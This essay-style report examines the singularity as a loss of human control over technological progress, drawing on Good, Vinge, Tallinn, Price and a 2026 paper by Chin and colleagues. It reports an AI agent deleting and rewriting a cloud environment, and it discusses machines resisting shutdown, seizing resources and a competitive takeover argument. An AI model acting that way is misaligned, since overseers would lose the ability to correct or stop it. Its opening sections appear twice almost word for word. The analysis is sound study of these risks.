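# The singularity as a loss of human control over technological progress, and the argument that many intelligent machines would steer it

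## What it means to lose control of technological progress

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people transform technology and human society. Writers use the term for several different events. One is a loss of control, after which people no longer decide the direction of technological progress, meaning which questions researchers pursue and which technologies they develop. Direction is separate from speed, since a government can double its research budget to speed up progress without changing what the money is for.

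### Three senses of "singularity"

The term "singularity" goes back to a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recorded it in a 1958 obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in human history, "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". This is a thin basis for a concept, because the remark doesn't mention intelligent machines, and Ulam gave the gist in his own words, so it is not certain which of the two men chose "singularity". In the sentence just before, Ulam quoted von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose their scientific curiosity and turn to entirely different things, which would also change the direction of progress, though people would make that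 change themselves.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) reproduced this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

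If Good's argument is right, people no longer need to invent anything, but whether they still choose what the machines invent depends on how docile the machines are. Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not raising an alarm. He added that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles.

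The loop in Good's argument, in which AI systems repeatedly help to build more capable successors, is now called recursive self-improvement. "Intelligence explosion" is the stronger claim that this loop runs fast and carries machines far past human ability. The loop could also run slowly, or each round could yield less than the last. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues note in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that later authors renamed Good's explosion "the Singularity", which partly explains why the word now covers so much.

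Vinge did the most to spread the idea of the singularity, and he considered superhuman intelligence essential to it. He expected technology to create such intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Without it, he thought, the accelerating progress von Neumann described would only produce more technical riches than anyone could absorb. He expected superhuman intelligence to make progress much faster and existing models of the world stop working, so that nobody could foresee what came next. From the human point of view, he wrote, the change would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

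These are different claims, and any of them could be true without the others. Suppose laboratories found new drugs ten times as fast while health ministries went on picking the diseases. The pace alone would have taken no decision away from anybody. (It might do so indirectly, since a committee that meets twice a year can hardly supervise work that changes every week. Speed can be a cause of lost control without being the same thing.)

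Losing control of technological progress is also different from being unable to predict it. Anyone who funds basic research does so without knowing what it will produce. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematician, who can be in control of their work without knowing at the start which theorem they will prove. The paper also gives the sunrise as an example of something people can predict reliably but not control.

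The claim that humans will lose control of technological progress is about who decides its course. They could lose control slowly, and even after predicting the loss correctly. The word "singularity" alone doesn't make clear whether a speaker means loss of control, rapid change or unpredictability, and this includes its use by the technology executives who announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun.

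### Six decisions that steer a technology

In practice, six steering decisions determine the course of a technology, and developing an ordinary drug involves all of them. The claim that people decide the course of progress is too vague to check unless it refers to these decisions.

- Choosing aims: the board of a company decides to go after drug-resistant tuberculosis and to leave baldness alone.
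- Allocating resources: somebody gives the project forty chemists and a budget, which some other project then has to do without.
- Planning the work: the research team picks the compounds to make, the order of the tests and the design of the trials in patients.
- Judging results: statisticians and doctors decide whether the drop in infections is real, and whether a sign of liver damage matters.
- Releasing: a regulator approves the drug and the company puts it on sale.
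- Stopping: a safety committee halts the trial, the board cancels the project, or the regulator pulls the drug from pharmacies years later.

No single person holds all six, with or without machines, and some matter more than others. The person who plans a tuberculosis project can make it better or worse, but can't turn it into a project on something else. Someone who can only stop the project has no means of starting another. Judging results matters more than its place on the list suggests, because the other five depend on it. A board that cannot tell good evidence from bad still has the right to choose, but it has no sound basis for its choices.

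The decisions also differ in how easily anyone can catch a mistake. Chin and colleagues separate strategic decisions from tactical and operational ones, and observe that strategic decisions are hard to prove wrong at the time and for long afterwards. People can spot a faulty test protocol within weeks, but they may never recognize that they spent a decade on the wrong disease. A machine's influence over the choice of aims would therefore be harder to notice than its influence over laboratory procedure.

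### Losing the work, the choices or the way back

Humans can stop doing the work of technological progress, stop making the choices about it, or lose the ability to reverse those choices, and these three losses are easy to confuse.

Machines might take over the laboratory work in tuberculosis research, making and testing every compound overnight with no chemist in the building, while the board, the doctors and the regulator still decide everything they decided before. That would be serious for chemists, but people would still control the direction of research.

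People can also do the work and lose the choice, as when technicians spend their days carrying out experiments that a planning program selected. Probably more often, people still sign off on choices they no longer make. Chin and colleagues describe a Starbucks promotion in South Korea in May 2026, which advertised a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. The company's internal investigation traced the offensive slogan to a generative AI tool. Seven people had reportedly taken part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed without opening the attachments, and the slogan was reportedly added later without being submitted for approval. The case shows that people can hold the power to release something without actually exercising it, though a marketing slogan is very different from a research programme, and careless sign-off is much older than AI.

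Delegation means handing a decision to a machine while keeping the formal right to take it back, and sometimes people do. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for staff, and the company shrank its workforce. Chin and colleagues recount that service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and that the chief executive conceded the cuts had gone too far and resumed hiring. Klarna could reverse course because people who can answer customers are not hard to find.

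People can't take back work they have delegated to machines once they can no longer do it themselves. Chin and colleagues cite two studies that bear on this risk. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues found that endoscopists who had worked continuously with AI detected fewer adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In randomised trials by Liu and colleagues, people who worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning solved 57% of the test problems, against 73% for people who had never had the assistant. These results concern individuals doing narrow tasks, so they can't tell us how a research institute would cope after ten years of delegation. They do support the idea that people's ability to take over can decay while delegation is going well and nobody has a reason to check it.

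Lack of skill is only one reason people may lose control. An owner may also find a system too expensive to replace, or be unable to switch it off because it runs somewhere out of reach. In either case the owner still has the formal right to take the decision back, but no practical way to do so.

People can lose control of a technology they have released and still control technological progress. If biologists release a self-spreading genetic change into wild mosquitoes, it may be impossible to recall, but the biologists still decide what to build next. The singularity concerns authority over that next decision. A society that had handed over all the work and all six steering decisions, but could resume them next year, would have lost nothing permanently. However, it might not find out whether it could resume them until it tried.

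### Control in degrees, and control that nobody gains

This report has so far used "control" without defining it. Chin and colleagues complain that most writing on loss of control doesn't define it either. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals whose outcome is not already certain and to achieve them reliably, or "set and get goals" for short. They ask whether people can still bring about what they want, rather than the usual question of whether people can restrain a particular AI system.

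They list four requirements for control. First, whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals. Second, there must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Third, there must be enough capacity to cope with whatever happens in the surroundings, which they call requisite variety, after the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. Fourth, the goals of any subordinate parts must fit the larger goal well enough. In the drug example, the doctors who judge results do the sensing, so a company with worthless trial data fails the second requirement even if its chemists are superb.

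The definition has a simple formal version. Let $g$ be a goal and $s$ a system for reaching it, such as a company, a laboratory or a machine. Then

$$f(g, s) \in \{\text{yes}, \text{no}\}$$

returns "yes" when $g$ is plausible and $s$ has a good chance of achieving it. An actor is in control of $g$ if at least one system available to that actor gives "yes". The function itself has no middle value. Degrees enter because an actor has many goals, can be in control of some and not others, and shares the world with other actors for whom the answers differ. Hence the paper's insistence that any claim of lost control should specify *who* has lost it and *at what level*.

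The level of control matters because it is possible to control a whole without controlling its parts. A delivery company controls its deliveries without deciding how its drivers take corners. Similarly, a laboratory that lets a machine plan its experiments gives up some low-level control but perhaps none at higher levels. Who has control matters just as much. Two of the routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge listed involve enhancing people, either through intimate links with computers or by biologically improving the brain. If a small enhanced group then steered technology, most people would have lost control even though some had kept it.

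Chin and colleagues say that people can lose control of technological progress without machines gaining it, and I see no good reason to disagree with their examples.

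## What it means to lose control of technological progress

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people transform technology and human society. Writers have used the word for several different events. On one reading, the decisive event is a loss of control, after which people no longer decide the direction of technological progress, meaning which questions researchers pursue and which technologies get developed. Direction is separate from speed, since a government can double its research budget without changing what the money is for.

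### Three senses of "singularity"

The term "singularity" goes back to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which his friend Stanislaw Ulam reported in a 1958 obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in human history, "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". This is a thin basis for a concept. Ulam paraphrased the conversation, so it is not certain which man chose the word "singularity", and the remark does not mention intelligent machines. In the preceding sentence, Ulam quoted von Neumann's thought that people might one day lose their present scientific curiosity and turn to entirely different things. That would also change the direction of progress, but people would be making the change.

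In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) reproduced this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

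If Good's argument is right, people no longer need to invent anything. Whether they still choose what the machines invent is a separate question, and Good made the answer depend on the machine being docile. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not raising an alarm. But he also wrote that such machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles.

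The loop in Good's argument is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly help to build more capable successors. "Intelligence explosion" is the stronger claim that this loop runs fast and carries machines far past human ability. The loop could also run slowly, or each round could yield less improvement than the last. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues note in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that later authors renamed Good's explosion "the Singularity", which partly explains why the word is now used so broadly.

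Vinge did a great deal to spread the idea of the singularity. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, accelerating progress would end in more technical riches than anyone could absorb. With it, he expected progress to become much faster and existing models of the world to stop working, so that nobody could foresee what would come next. He wrote that, from the human point of view, the change would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

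These are different claims, and any of them could be true without the others. Suppose laboratories found new drugs ten times as fast while health ministries went on picking the diseases. The pace alone would have taken no decision away from anybody. (It might do so indirectly, since a committee that meets twice a year can hardly supervise work that changes every week. Speed can be a cause of lost control without being the same thing.)

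Unpredictability is also different from loss of control. Anyone who funds basic research accepts not knowing what it will produce. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematician who sets out to prove a theorem without knowing which one, but can still be in control of the work. It also gives the opposite example of the sunrise, which people can predict as well as they can predict anything but cannot control.

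Losing control of technological progress means that humans no longer decide its course. This could happen slowly, and it could happen even to people who predicted it correctly. When someone uses the word "singularity" without explanation, it is unclear whether they mean this loss of control, rapid change or unpredictability. The same is true of the technology executives who announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun.

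### Six decisions that steer a technology

The claim that people decide the course of progress is too vague to check. In practice, six steering decisions determine the course of a technology, and developing an ordinary drug involves all of them.

- Choosing aims: the board of a company decides to go after drug-resistant tuberculosis and to leave baldness alone.
- Allocating resources: somebody gives the project forty chemists and a budget, which some other project then has to do without.
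- Planning the work: the research team picks the compounds to make, the order of the tests and the design of the trials in patients.
- Judging results: statisticians and doctors decide whether the drop in infections is real, and whether a sign of liver damage matters.
- Releasing: a regulator approves the drug and the company puts it on sale.
- Stopping: a safety committee halts the trial, the board cancels the project, or the regulator pulls the drug from pharmacies years later.

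No single person holds all six, with or without machines, and the six are not equally important. Someone who plans the work on a tuberculosis project can make it better or worse but cannot change its goal. Someone who can only stop the project cannot start a different one. Judging results matters more than its place on the list suggests, because the other five depend on it. A board that cannot tell good evidence from bad still has the right to choose, but it has no sound basis for its choices.

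The decisions also differ in how easily mistakes can be caught. Chin and colleagues separate strategic decisions from tactical and operational ones, and observe that strategic decisions are hard to prove wrong when they are made and for a long time afterwards. Researchers may discover a faulty test protocol within weeks, but they may spend a decade on the wrong disease without ever recognizing the error. A machine's influence over the choice of aims would therefore be harder to notice than its influence over laboratory procedure.

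### Losing the work, the choices or the way back

People could lose their role in doing the work of technological development, their power to make choices about it, or their ability to reverse those choices. These three losses are easily confused.

Machines could take over the work of research, which would be a serious matter for chemists, while people still set its direction. For example, machines might make and test every tuberculosis compound overnight, with no chemist in the building, while the board, the doctors and the regulator go on deciding everything they decided before.

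People can also keep doing the work but lose the choice of what to work on, as when technicians spend their days carrying out experiments that a planning program selected. Probably more often, people still sign off on a choice they no longer make. Chin and colleagues describe a Starbucks promotion in South Korea in May 2026, which advertised a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. According to the company's internal investigation, the slogan that caused the outrage came from a generative AI tool. Seven people had reportedly taken part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed without opening the attachments, and somebody reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. A marketing slogan is very different from a research programme, and careless sign-off is much older than AI, but the case shows how people can hold the power to release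 something without actually exercising it.

People who delegate a decision to a machine keep the formal right to take it back, and sometimes they do. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for staff, and the company shrank its workforce. Chin and colleagues recount that service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and that the company conceded it had gone too far and resumed hiring. Klarna could do this because people who can do customer service are not hard to find.

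People cannot take back delegated work once they have lost the ability to do it themselves. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, cited by Chin and colleagues, found that endoscopists detected fewer adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, after continuous use of AI. Chin and colleagues also report randomised trials by Liu and colleagues, in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. These results concern individuals doing narrow tasks, so they cannot show how a research institute would cope after ten years of delegation. They do support the idea that people's ability to take over can decay while delegation is going well, when nobody has a reason to check it.

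Losing the skill to make a decision is only one way to lose control of it. An owner may also find a system too expensive to replace, or may be unable to switch it off because it runs somewhere out of reach. In either case, the owner keeps the formal right to take the decision back but cannot exercise it in practice.

People can also do irreversible things without machines. If biologists release a self-spreading genetic change into wild mosquitoes, people may never be able to recall it, but the biologists still decide what to build next. The singularity concerns authority over that next decision, even if earlier products can't be recalled. A society that had handed over all the work and all six steering decisions, but could resume them next year, would have delegated a great deal without permanently losing control. However, it might not find out whether it could resume them until it tried.

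### Control in degrees, and control that nobody gains

Chin and colleagues complain that most writing on loss of control never defines control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals whose outcome is not already certain, and to achieve them reliably. They therefore ask whether people can still bring about what they want, rather than the usual question of whether people can restrain a particular AI system.

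They list four requirements for control. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. There must be enough capacity to cope with whatever happens in the surroundings, which they call requisite variety, after the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. And the goals of any subordinate parts must fit the larger goal well enough. In the drug example, the doctors who judge results do the sensing, so a company with superb chemists but worthless trial data fails the second requirement.

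The definition has a simple formal version. Let $g$ be a goal and $s$ a system for reaching it, such as a company, a laboratory or a machine. Then

$$f(g, s) \in \{\text{yes}, \text{no}\}$$

returns "yes" when $g$ is plausible and $s$ has a good chance of achieving it. An actor is in control of $g$ if at least one system available to that actor gives "yes". The function itself has no middle value. Degrees enter because an actor has many goals, can be in control of some and not others, and shares the world with other actors for whom the answers differ. Hence the paper's insistence on asking *who* has lost control and *at what level*.

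The level of control matters because controlling a whole does not require controlling its parts. A delivery company controls its deliveries without deciding how its drivers take corners. Similarly, a laboratory that lets a machine plan its experiments has given up some low-level control but perhaps none at higher levels. Who has control matters just as much. Two of the routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge listed involve enhancing people, either through close links with computers or through biological improvement of the brain. If a small enhanced group then steered technology, some people would have kept control but most would have lost it.

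Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without machines gaining it, and their examples support this. AI lets people produce weak scientific papers faster than moderators and reviewers can deal with them, so the reviewers lose some of their ability to judge results, but no machine gains it. In an older case that didn't involve AI, two booksellers on Amazon each let a program reprice their stock. The programs reacted to each other, and the price of one book climbed above $23 million. Neither seller wanted this, and nobody was going to buy the book at that price.

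This concept is broad enough to count a skidding truck as a loss of control, and the paper grants that such losses have existed for a long time. It needs further criteria to distinguish a broken thermostat from the end of human direction over technology. Stix and colleagues, whom Chin and colleagues cite, grade losses by severity and persistence, which helps. In these terms, the singularity is an extreme case on every scale: the "who" is humanity, the level is the direction of progress, and the loss lasts because people can no longer reset the goals.

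Humanity is hard to treat as the one in control, though, because it has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. Some writers conclude that people never had control and so cannot lose it. Vinge came close to this view when he argued that progress towards superhuman machines would continue even if every government feared it, because whoever held back would only ensure that someone else got there first.

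The objection applies to control by a central plan, but control doesn't have to take that form. Chin and colleagues point out that mathematics as a field sets and reaches goals, although nobody is in charge of it. People control technology if they make the six steering decisions and different decisions would lead to different technology. This control is modest and spread among many people who often work against each other, but it could still be lost.

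### One system or many

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting without approval of each step. For example, an agent told to fix a fault might read the code, edit it, run the tests and install the result, making many small choices that no person reviews. Chin and colleagues report that in December 2025 an agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote an entire environment on Amazon's cloud service, and an outage of more than 13 hours followed. They interpret this as an agent resetting its owner's goals, and they are willing to say that a sufficiently goal-directed system sets goals whether or not it is conscious. One could equally say that Kiro chose a drastic way to pursue a goal that people had given it. Under either interpretation, someone had given it more authority than they intended.

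If agents came to steer technological progress, there might be one or many. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a superintelligent machine or a world government made up of people. In the multi-agent picture, there is no such agency, and the direction of progress emerges from the interaction of many AI systems. Vinge allowed for something in between, since he thought that a large computer network might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity and guessed that a strongly superhuman mind would itself be a society of very competent components.

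The number of machines does not determine which picture applies, because a million copies of one agent carrying out one plan amount to a singleton, while five rival systems do not. Having many machines also does not guarantee that they are independent. In 2025 figures cited by Chin and colleagues, Tully and colleagues found that three companies accounted for 88% of business use of large language models through programming interfaces, so thousands of agents may share a few models and the same faults.

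The two pictures differ most in what people would have to do to regain control. With a singleton, they would have to overcome a single agency, which might resist. If there were many systems, people could perhaps switch off any one of them, but others could take over its role, and no system could agree to a halt on behalf of the rest.

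## The argument that human decisions stop mattering past a threshold

The fear that machines will take control of human affairs is older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler had signed "Cellarius". Butler applied the theory of evolution to machinery. He traced a line from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, and observed that machines had developed far faster than animals or plants. In his account, people took the place of natural selection by keeping and improving the machines that served them well. He concluded that people were building their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves.

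In Butler's letter, people lose their position by growing dependent on machines, as more of them spend their lives tending and improving them. The machines never rebel. Butler called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, it would prove that their servitude had already begun. This can serve as a test of lost control. People have lost it if they could no longer go back to living without machines, even if they still appear to be in charge. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this. Two years later he wrote to the same newspaper describing machines as extensions of the human body that make people more capable, and he returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

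The mathematician Alan Turing referred to *Erewhon* in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, and expected them to soon surpass human abilities. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said. Turing inferred that machines would take control because they would be more able, but he didn't explain who would give them control or why. Good and Vinge later described how machines might come to far exceed human ability, but a separate argument is still needed to show that this ability would lead to authority.

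### Tallinn's stairway and Price's mountain

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and one of the founding engineers of Skype, tried to supply that argument in a lecture on the "Intelligence Stairway", given in Cambridge, Vancouver and Sydney in 2012. In the Vancouver abstract, *Planetary Optimization and Advanced General Intelligences* (Tallinn, 2012), he described evolution as a set of competing processes that began 4 billion years ago and optimise for the fitness of whatever copies itself. Evolution produced humans, who with technology gained more "optimisation power" than evolution (roughly, more ability to push the world towards particular outcomes). Tallinn asked whether computers smarter than their makers would cause another such change.

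Each stair is therefore a process that shapes the future and creates the process that replaces it. 33rd Square's *Jaan Tallinn On The Intelligence Stairway* (2012) reports on the Sydney lecture. Tallinn concluded there that if the answer to his question is yes, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, would end human-driven technological progress.

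The stairway analogy rests on very few cases, and the most relevant one, evolution, differs in an important way because people can see a successor coming and refuse to build it. Evolution had no aims, so it never decided anything and had no authority to lose. Still, its history gives no reason to expect that a product will go on serving the process that made it, since people invented contraception even though natural selection had shaped their desires around reproduction.

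The technology writer John Naughton, who attended the Cambridge lecture, recalls in *Are we really "evolution's biggest mistake"?* that the audience was intrigued but unconvinced. One listener thought Tallinn made far too much of computer chess and of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Another, probably an economist, doubted that computers would ever understand context. Both objections were about the computers of 2012 and hold up poorly now. Neither addresses the weaker part of the lecture, Tallinn's inference that machines with enough ability would be in control.

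Naughton didn't understand why Tallinn expected the machines to cause an environmental catastrophe. In an interview in Estonian World's *Rise of The Machines*, Tallinn explained that gorillas are dying out, although nobody is conspiring against them, because the dominant species is rearranging the planet for its own purposes. Naughton's colleague Anil Madhavapeddy objected that an advanced AI would look for richer resources in space and would be in no hurry. If he is right, people might survive, but they would still have lost control to the machines.

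The philosopher Huw Price heard Tallinn's worries in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011, and the two of them went on to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the cosmologist Martin Rees. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, rests his own case on three propositions:

- The level and general shape of human intelligence are contingent, a product of biological constraints and accidents. A brain has to fit through a birth canal, for instance, and run on a limited supply of food.
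- This intelligence is nevertheless essential to people, because it largely makes them who they are and accounts for their success.
- Technology is likely to give people the means to get round the biological constraints, either by altering their own minds or by building machines with comparable abilities.

Price compares human intelligence to Mount Fuji, where people have lived for hundreds of generations. The mountain's height has hardly changed, and it has let them dominate everything around it. If technology can raise new and higher peaks, human life will lose its most important fixed point. Price mentions the possibility that machines will have "taken the reins", but also allows that people might extend their own intelligence or become posthuman. He concludes that there is cause for concern, a much weaker claim than Turing's expectation that machines would take control.

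Price answers the complaint that nobody knows what intelligence is by pointing to what it does. Humans control their environment better than any other species, and machines might one day do this better still. He expects some people to dispute the word "control", and replies that machines already control things in some sense, since they drive cars. But a self-driving car steers toward a destination its passenger picks. Price's example shows that machines can control things, but leaves open whether they would ever choose aims.

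### The argument in five steps

None of these authors sets out the whole argument in order. The version below combines their contributions and makes the part about competition explicit.

1. Whoever is best at developing technology sets its direction.
2. Machines will become better at developing technology than people.
3. Technological progress will then no longer need human work.
4. Keeping people in the decisions will cost speed, and competition will punish anyone who pays that cost.
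5. Human decisions will therefore stop being decisive, in the sense that different human decisions would no longer lead to different technology.

Tallinn's stairway and Price's mountain both support the claim that the best developer sets the direction (step 1), but only when comparing species, as chimpanzees have no say in what people invent. The claim is false as a general rule within human society, since the best chemist in a company rarely chooses which diseases it works on.

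Price gives two arguments that machines could overtake people (step 2). First, he argues that biology produced human intelligence mostly with the matter inside human skulls, which scientists can study and in principle imitate. Second, he asks doubters what level of intelligence machines could reach. If machines could match a fish or an early mammal, Price has no idea what biology did next that no machine could do. He concedes that biology may already have reached the maximum, or that people may be unable to work out its methods for a long time. His case therefore makes it plausible that machines could overtake people, but it doesn't establish when.

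Tallinn bases the end of human work (step 3) on software. Once computers can program, he told the interviewer, "they basically take over technological progress", because software already runs most of it. But doing all the work is not the same as having control, just as a programmer who takes over all the work in a company has not yet taken over the company. Some current evidence supports the narrower claim that people are doing less of the work. In ERR News' *AI professor*, a 2026 interview, Meelis Kull of the University of Tartu observes that the human role in training AI models is steadily shrinking, though he puts the threat to civilisation from present systems close to zero. Laboratory tests and factories may also keep progress slow, but that would not mean it still needed people.

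Among people, the best developer does not always set the direction of development. If they did, the argument could conclude that humans lose control as soon as machines become the best developers, without any claim about speed. Instead, something else has to turn greater ability into authority, and competition is the main candidate. The argument therefore depends most on the claim that human involvement is a competitive disadvantage (step 4).

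A small calculation shows how much that claim depends on which decisions people keep. Suppose machines need $m$ days for one round of research, and people halt the work for $h$ days of deliberation after every $k$ rounds. Compared with work that never halts, the project takes longer by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{h}{km}.$$

If a round takes one day and people spend two days checking every round, the project takes three times as long. A competitor who skips the checks will win easily. If people instead meet for five days once a year to reconsider the research aims, the project takes about 1.4% longer, a delay that hardly any competitor could exploit. Competition would therefore push people out of planning and routine judging long before it stopped them from choosing aims.

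This protection weakens as machines get faster. If they become a hundred times faster and people still reconsider the aims after every 365 rounds, the same five-day meeting follows every three and a half days of machine work, and the project takes about 2.4 times as long as it would without meetings. People could meet less often, but each choice of aims would have to cover far more research.

The numbers are invented, and they rest on two assumptions that favour the machines: that the machines sit idle during the meeting, when they could continue with the old plan, and that human deliberation adds nothing. The five days are worthwhile if the company catches a ruinous mistake, and a rival that didn't stop may have spent them pursuing the wrong plan. Human involvement puts a company at a competitive disadvantage only when it does more harm than good. That is more likely the better machine judgement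 becomes relative to human judgement, so this step depends on the claim that machines will become better than people at judging results as well as at producing them.

### Owners and abler employees

People often direct others who are more capable than they are. A shareholder who can't write code may own a software company, and a minister with no medical training sets the budget of a health service. Authority doesn't necessarily go to the most capable, so being able to develop technology doesn't bring a right to direct it.

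The usual reply is that these owners can judge the results, at least roughly, and can dismiss the employee, but might be unable to do either with machines.

Owners can often judge a result without understanding how it was produced. They can see whether a patient recovers or a bridge carries its load. But these checks come after the event, and they work badly for the choice of aims, where Chin and colleagues observed that mistakes can stay hidden for many years. Owners who cannot check the work themselves hire auditors and get second opinions. They could also use a second AI system to check the first, provided the two don't share a model and its faults.

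Dismissing a superintelligent machine may also be difficult. Tallinn points out that engineers normally build a first version of something and then refine it, which here would mean switching off the first version. "If this thing is smarter than you, how do you turn it off?" he asks. In *TI pioneer*, an Estonian-language interview with ERR Novaator, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that a universal off switch for AI agents is technically difficult but essential, because nobody can simply pull the plug on a capable system. He wants a cryptographic shutdown code that a misbehaving system cannot crack, disable or escape by copying itself. Russell's view is less gloomy than Tallinn's question suggests, since he thinks owners could keep the power of dismissal if somebody built the means in advance.

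Even a machine with a simple goal could resist being dismissed. Price describes the worry about "dumb optimizers", machines with a goal as simple as making furniture, which work out that they could make far more of it by seizing resources that people need to live. Dismissal could also fail without any resistance. Klarna could go back to human staff, but a company whose research no living person understands would find nobody able to take over the work.

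Owners don't always keep control of human employees. Shareholders in large companies mostly follow managers who know the business better, and ministers depend on officials to write the options they choose from. The comparison with employees therefore shows that the ablest aren't always in charge, but it doesn't show that people would stay in charge of abler machines. People would keep their authority as long as they could judge the machines' results, stop the work and get it done some other way.

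### Whether oversight is a choice

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, criticizes many analyses for casting humans as passive observers once AI can improve itself. He defines "singularity" differently, as a period in which major breakthroughs come so quickly that they change the human condition within a lifetime. He argues that whether this process runs without human oversight, under close human guidance or somewhere in between will be "more of a choice rather than an inevitability".

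Zeki Doruk Erden's reason is the way the machines are designed. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which learn by adjusting enormous numbers of numerical parameters. He finds two basic faults in them. First, training a network on a new task tends to destroy what it learned from earlier ones, because training adjusts the whole network to fit the new data. Second, the knowledge is spread across the parameters in a way that nobody can read, so people can push the system's behaviour in a desired direction during training but cannot directly change a particular part.

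Erden proposes to borrow from evolutionary developmental biology, the study of how organisms' bodies develop and how that development evolves. Organisms reuse a set of stable core processes, which higher-level controls switch on and off. New variation arises locally without damaging the rest. An AI system built this way would store what it learned in separate modules, arranged in levels, and add new ones where needed. Erden expects its internal structure to resemble well-organised software more than today's networks. Experts could inspect and alter it, though understanding all of it might take several experts with different specialties.

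Erden expects the same design to drive the singularity. A system that keeps its old knowledge can build a better model of its surroundings, use the model to act more effectively, gather new information through those actions, and improve the model again. It could also modify its surroundings, as people do when they make tools. Erden grants that such a system could repeat this cycle without human supervision, and claims only that people could supervise it if they wanted to.

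This answer to the five-step argument has two gaps. First, the design barely exists. Erden points to a few early demonstrations, but the chatbots people use in 2026 still run on large language models, which are neural networks of the kind he calls incomprehensible. Second, he argued in early 2025 that such networks cannot drive accelerating progress. That would postpone the problem, but his claim needs checking against what AI systems have done in research since then.

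The other gap would remain even if the design worked perfectly, because reading a machine takes time. If a team of specialists needs a month to understand each new version, a competitor who skips the reading is a month ahead. A developer can choose oversight only for itself, and if it expects the others to skip it, it has a reason to skip it too. Kull makes the related point that the race to release products first encourages dangerous incidents.

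Tallinn's career shows how this reasoning affects someone who fears the outcome. *WSJ*, ERR News' 2026 summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes him as one of the earliest investors in the AI company Anthropic and says he believes developers are racing to build something that could end humanity. His friends and colleagues say that if he hadn't invested, somebody less concerned about safety might have taken his place. That may well be true, but almost anyone in the race could give the same reason for staying in it.

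Competition has this effect only while competitors are free to drop oversight. Drug companies would save years by skipping clinical trials, but they run them because regulators require every company to do so. In Palladium's *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power*, Tallinn looks for a comparable rule for AI and suggests that governments prepare to regulate large concentrations of computing power as they regulate nuclear materials. Algorithms are easy to hide, but satellites can observe big data centres and the energy they draw. He does not call for immediate limits, and he isn't sure they would be a good idea.

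Two other AI researchers defend the possibility of choice on more general grounds. In UNSW Sydney's *Toby Walsh*, Toby Walsh says it is wrong to think that technology will shape the future and people will just have to deal with it. Joanna Bryson, in *Artificial intelligence can scientists stop negative outcomes*, dislikes talk of AI taking over, because AI "just makes us smarter" and is no more alien than other human creations. She cares about whether people can keep regulating themselves, AI included, and thought they had done pretty well so far. Her position is close to that of Butler's second letter, which treats machines as extensions of the body. But the five-step argument doesn't require the machines to be alien. It would work just as well if the pressure to hand over decisions came entirely from other people.

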